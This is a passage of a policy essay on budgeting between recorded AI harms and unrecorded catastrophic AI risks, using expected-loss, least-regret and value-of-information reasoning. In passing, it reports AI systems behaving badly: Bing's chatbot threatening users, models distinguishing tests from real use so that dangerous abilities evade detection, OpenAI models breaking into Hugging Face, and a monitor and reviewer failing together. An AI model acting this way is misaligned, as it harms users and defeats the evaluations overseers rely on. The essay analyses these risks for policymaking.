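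That result depends heavily on the starting risk. The best share is 8.3% at a risk of 0.5% and zero at 0.1%. With the other assumptions unchanged, Jones's formula gives zero whenever the risk is below about 0.24% a decade. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the risk at 3% by 2100. Spread evenly, that is roughly 0.38% a decade, which would justify spending about 5% of output a year. The median superforecaster's estimate comes to about 0.05% a decade, which is too low to justify any spending.

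Jones also ran 10 million simulations with varying assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output, but it was zero in a third of the runs. The average mostly reflects the ranges Jones chose for the assumptions, including how effective spending is, which nobody has measured. The model is good evidence that a 1% risk of extinction would justify a very large budget, but it can't show that the risk is 1%.

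### A ceiling on the worst losses

A government could instead set a limit on the chance of disaster, for example by requiring that no AI failure have more than a 0.1% yearly chance of costing $100 billion or more. Risk B, at 0.5%, exceeds this limit and would have to fall by 80%. In the table above, spending $300 million cuts the risk by only about 15%, so the government would have to find better remedies, restrict the activity that creates the risk, or accept a risk above the limit.

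The ceiling prevents a government from trading a higher chance of ruin for many small savings. However, it leaves out cost and, like the insurers' 1-in-200-year capital rule, the amount by which a loss exceeds the threshold. It also gives everyone with a stake in the answer a reason to argue over whether B's chance is 0.09% or 0.11%, which no available evidence could settle.

A ceiling makes the most sense for irreversible losses. A society that loses $500 million every year can learn from its mistakes and adjust its budget. After extinction, or a permanent loss of control over AI, it could do neither, and an average annual loss doesn't reflect this difference. Jones cites work by Acemoglu and Lensman showing that it can be best to adopt a powerful technology later if its harm is irreversible.

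But smaller harms can also be irreversible. Someone may die this year because a chatbot encouraged suicide, or because a useful medical system was delayed. A government should therefore reserve the ceiling for losses from which society as a whole could not recover, and count every death in full under the other rules.

### Least regret

When experts can't agree on a probability, a funder can compare how badly each budget would turn out under each of their estimates. *Regret* is the difference between what a budget saves and what the best budget would have saved. The savings in the table above give these regrets for a $300 million budget:

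| Spending on A and B | Regret if B's chance is 0.05% | If 0.5% | If 5% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million, $0 | $0 | $180 million | $3,410 million | $3,410 million |
| $200 million, $100 million | $45 million | $0 | $980 million | $980 million |
| $100 million, $200 million | $156 million | $30 million | $200 million | $200 million |
| $0, $300 million | $352 million | $190 million | $0 | $352 million |

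The least-regret choice is to put $100 million into A and $200 million into B. The funder has to decide which probabilities belong in the table, but not which one is most likely. Without the 5% column, the least-regret choice would be $200 million for A and $100 million for B, so one expert with an extreme estimate can move a third of the budget.

Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, recommends the more cautious rule of *maximin*, choosing the policy with the best worst-case outcome. Under this rule, all $300 million would go to B. Tokson limits maximin to technologies with a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, so somebody still has to judge whether the probability is high enough for the rule to apply.

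Farber describes a compromise between hope and caution that averages the best and worst cases, using a weight the decision maker chooses. Here, the funder would average the 0.05% and 5% columns. If the 5% column gets a weight below about 2%, all the money goes to A. Between 2% and 12%, A gets two-thirds, and between 12% and 49% it gets one-third. Above 49%, all the money goes to B. The weight reflects attitude as much as evidence, but critics can at least see what it is.

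### Paying to find out

The funder could also pay for research into which estimate is right. Suppose the funder gives a 60% weight to a yearly chance of 0.05%, 35% to a chance of 0.5%, and 5% to a chance of 5%. With those weights, the best budget is $200 million for A and $100 million for B, which saves an average of $548 million. If research could reveal the true probability before the funder set the budget, the average saving would rise to $624 million. The difference, $76 million, is the *value of information*, the most the funder should pay for the answer when setting one year's budget.

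Real research is worth less than that because it only narrows the range, and it is worth nothing for this purpose if no possible result would change the budget. The rule therefore favors experiments on the most disputed steps, such as how much an AI system helps a novice with a dangerous task or how long a hospital can work without a system it relies on. The rule works badly when the decisive evidence would come only from the catastrophe.

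### Tiny probabilities and enormous losses

Any rule that multiplies probability by loss can become unreliable when the loss is enormous. At $10 million per life, the deaths of all 8 billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. If the yearly chance of this is one in a million, the expected loss is $80 billion a year, 32 times as much as Risk B. Spending $100 million would pay for itself if it lowered that chance by about an eighth of one percent. If the chance is one in a billion, the expected loss is $80 million a year, and the same spending would lose money even if it eliminated the risk.

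Nobody can tell a one-in-a-million chance of an AI catastrophe from a one-in-a-billion chance, so anyone seeking funding can propose the larger number. Maximin and least regret are vulnerable in the same way. A funder shouldn't put a probability into an average if it could be a thousand times too high and no available evidence would reveal the error. A scenario with such an uncertain probability may still deserve a small research grant to find out whether any step in it is realistic. A larger budget should require the same support as Risk B.

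### How much evidence a rule should need

Governments face a similar choice when they write laws. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call it the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, but one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Supporters of evidence-based AI policy worry most about rules based on wrong forecasts, which cost money, slow useful products and can leave the real problem untouched. In a 2024 article, Bommasani and 16 colleagues argued that "highly committal policy" should have to meet "a high evidentiary standard". On this view, officials should ask how much danger AI adds beyond older tools such as search engines. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, reasoned similarly in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic AI risks, and said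 that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science".

These supporters generally want governments to act while waiting for evidence. Many favor testing models before release, making companies disclose their safety practices and giving outside researchers legal protection. They think policy should help gather evidence, and they reserve the high standard of evidence for rules that would do significant harm if mistaken.

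Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the available evidence is itself biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers study easily measured problems, such as openly offensive output, more than subtle bias. And a technology can work safely for years before its first disaster, as the space shuttle Challenger did before it exploded in 1986. A high standard of proof therefore favors action on harms that are already familiar and visible. Casper and colleagues add that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used demands for more evidence to delay regulation.

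A standard that requires a record of catastrophes is wrong for unprecedented harms, because it would treat every one of them as impossible. But showing that the evidence is biased doesn't establish how far to correct for it. Journalists and researchers also have reasons to publicize frightening results, so the available evidence could exaggerate some dangers while hiding others. The history of tobacco is a good reason to check who benefits from delay, but it doesn't show that any particular AI risk is real.

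Distinguishing two kinds of regulation resolves much of the dispute. *Substantive* regulation limits what developers may do, for example by banning the release of certain models. *Process* regulation governs how they work, such as by requiring them to assess risks and report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but not process rules, because process rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 possible measures, including independent risk assessments, records of security practices and protection for whistleblowers.

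One argument for a registration rule is that its main downside, some unnecessary paperwork, is "practically negligible". That is probably true for the largest developers, which have already promised many of these measures. It is less certain for smaller ones, and a regulator can also receive more reports than it can read. Still, a government needs far less confidence that a catastrophe will happen to require an incident log than to ban a product.

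An *if-then commitment* can narrow the remaining disagreement. A developer or government agrees in advance that if a model shows a certain dangerous ability, certain protections must be in place. For example, if a model can replace an expert adviser on biological weapons, its developer must keep the weights secure enough that terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. An article in the newsletter Transformer argues that people with opposite forecasts can support such a rule, since it imposes few burdens unless the ability appears. A test result is enough to trigger the protections, so nobody has to wait for an attack.

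An if-then commitment depends on tests that can detect the dangerous ability it covers. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected. Developers should therefore also state in the commitment what happens when testers can't rule the ability out. In 2025, several developers couldn't rule out dangerous abilities related to biological weapons and added safeguards before releasing their models.

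### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harm?

Many critics object to the attention as well as the money that unrecorded catastrophes receive. In their view, someone wrongly arrested after a false face match needs help now, and talk of extinction lets companies and politicians discuss an imaginary victim instead. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* examines, urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI was already causing harm. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes a related complaint on behalf of poorer countries, quoting the charge that wealthy countries try to reduce future suffering "while remaining ignorant of actual suffering".

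*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that governments should deal with bias, job losses and concentrated power first because these harms are demonstrable, whereas decades of AI research have produced no strategic misalignment or runaway self-improvement. The argument about the record is weaker now that OpenAI's models have broken into Hugging Face. The moral argument doesn't depend on the record, because victims of recorded harms have a claim to help even if the unrecorded risks are real.

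The claim that talk of catastrophe takes help away from people already harmed by AI is a causal one, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks it into steps. In one version, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then distracts from present harms. But ChatGPT's success may have caused both the investment and the fear, and more investment needn't reduce attention to present harms.

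The best test so far is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three experiments from 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as an existential threat, while others read about its immediate harms, read about its benefits or saw no headlines. All of them then rated various risks.

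The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They didn't lower the equivalent ratings for immediate harms, which rose by 0.18 points in the first study. In every group of the third study, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

One result did point toward distraction. In the second study, people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the many hypotheses tested, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). The third study, with 4,800 participants, found no such effect.

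The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about present harms, but much weaker evidence about governments and funders. Participants could rate every risk highly without having to divide a limited budget, as funders do. The experiments also measured reactions to one set of headlines, not the effect of years of lobbying and news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, also concludes that the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention remain an open question.

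The evidence is mixed on whether talk of extinction draws institutions away from AI's present harms. In August 2023, a few months after many AI leaders signed a statement on extinction risk, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, more than twice its 2021 grant. President Biden's executive order that October covered bias, fraud and privacy as well as more extreme dangers. Neither example shows what would have happened without the talk of extinction, and money for present harms might have grown faster.

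The *International AI Safety Report* supports the critics' case. Its 2026 edition dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition had covered, to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI's abilities. It still covers scams, sexual deepfakes and job losses. Bengio and colleagues intend the report to complement a United Nations panel with a wider remit. This division of labor is sensible if governments give the panel as much attention as the report, but otherwise the omitted harms will get less attention than before.

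Other factors may shape companies' priorities more than the debate about extinction does. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on neglected AI risks, attributes these priorities to what the law already covers, what affects companies' business and which threats are easy to identify, but calls for further work to test these explanations. If they are right, less debate about extinction wouldn't by itself lead companies to spend much on reducing harms that are legal, profitable and hard to measure.

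### Measures that serve both lists

Some spending reduces both recorded harms and unrecorded catastrophes. Suppose a $100 million measure cuts Risk A by 12%, saving $60 million, and Risk B by 2%, saving an expected $50 million if B has a 0.5% chance of happening each year. Neither saving covers the cost alone, but together they come to $110 million. If B's yearly chance is only 0.05%, the expected saving on B falls to $5 million and the total no longer covers the cost, so reducing both kinds of risk is not a sufficient reason to fund a measure.

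Incident investigation is the strongest candidate for work that helps with both recorded and unrecorded risks. An investigator who finds out why an agent leaked one customer's data may also discover that its monitor and its human reviewer fail together, a weakness that could also allow much larger failures. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of points on which AI researchers widely agree, asks policymakers to set up reporting by frontier developers that would produce such evidence.

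Model evaluation can cover both recorded and unrecorded risks if testers use their access to examine both. The tests differ, since a model's responses to a suicidal teenager reveal little about its biological weapons risk. But the same outside team can run both kinds of test on the same model before release, and can check whether safeguards hold up in long conversations or when users try to evade them.

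Some security measures reduce both recorded and unrecorded risks, while others mainly reduce one kind. Repairing software in hospitals and power companies protects them from ordinary criminals today and from more capable AI later. Protecting a frontier model's weights mainly prevents large-scale misuse, and does not help someone denied a loan by a biased system. Weight protection therefore belongs on the list for unrecorded risks unless someone can show that it also reduces recorded ones.

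*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) goes further and argues that present harms can make other existential risks worse. For example, if deepfakes leave people unable to trust official warnings, a government may respond less well to a pandemic. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't estimate how likely it is. Funders should ask for a specific chain of events, as they would for any other catastrophe. Otherwise, every present harm could qualify for money from both lists.

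### A procedure with two lists

In a single ranking, B's position depends almost entirely on a probability that may be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. A funder can contain that error by keeping recorded and unrecorded risks apart:

1. Make a recorded list. Estimate each harm's yearly total, weighted by severity and corrected as far as possible for missing reports. Then rank the available programs by benefit per dollar.
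2. Make an unrecorded list. Admit a risk only with a chain of events, a range for its yearly chance and loss, and a source for each figure. Rank programs by how plausible their break-even cuts are at the low, middle and high estimates.
3. Put measures that serve both lists in a shared fund, and count each saving only once.
4. Give each list a stated share of money and staff, with a minimum below which it can't fall before the next review.
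5. Write down which findings would move effort, in which direction and by how much.
6. Set a review date, and name somebody other than the original ranker to carry out the review.

No formula can determine the shares. With the figures used here, least regret gives B either a third or two-thirds of the money, depending on whether the 5% estimate is included. A national funder might choose 50% for recorded risks, 30% for unrecorded ones and 20% for the shared fund. A consumer-protection agency should put a much larger share into recorded harms, and an agency responsible for biological security should put more into unrecorded ones. Each should also consider what others already fund. Money moved away from unrecorded risks needn't go to recorded AI harms. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that doubts about an AI catastrophe can also strengthen the case for spending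 on poverty, global health or climate change.

The named findings keep the shares from hardening into habit. They should concern things that somebody can observe before a catastrophe, and some should be able to take money away from each list:

| Finding | Change in the budget |
|---|---|
| In a controlled trial, novices with a new model complete a dangerous task twice as often as novices without it | 5% of the total moves to unrecorded risks |
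| A developer discovers that somebody has stolen a frontier model's weights | 10% moves to unrecorded risks at once |
| Outside testers repeatedly fail to defeat a safeguard that a scenario assumes will fail | 5% moves to recorded risks |
| Harm per use doubles for a major recorded risk, with no change in reporting | 5% moves to recorded risks |

The percentages are illustrative, but the funder should set its own before the results arrive. Otherwise each side can explain away results it dislikes. One person will see a failed safeguard test as proof of danger, while another will see it as a reason to buy a better safeguard.

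Reviews every six months, or sooner if a named finding occurs, would suit the present pace of AI development. The reviewer should compare the previous forecasts with what happened, check whether programs on the unrecorded list produced the measurements they promised, and remove scenarios whose proponents still can't say what would lower their estimates. If a review is more than a month late, new grants from both lists should stop until it takes place.
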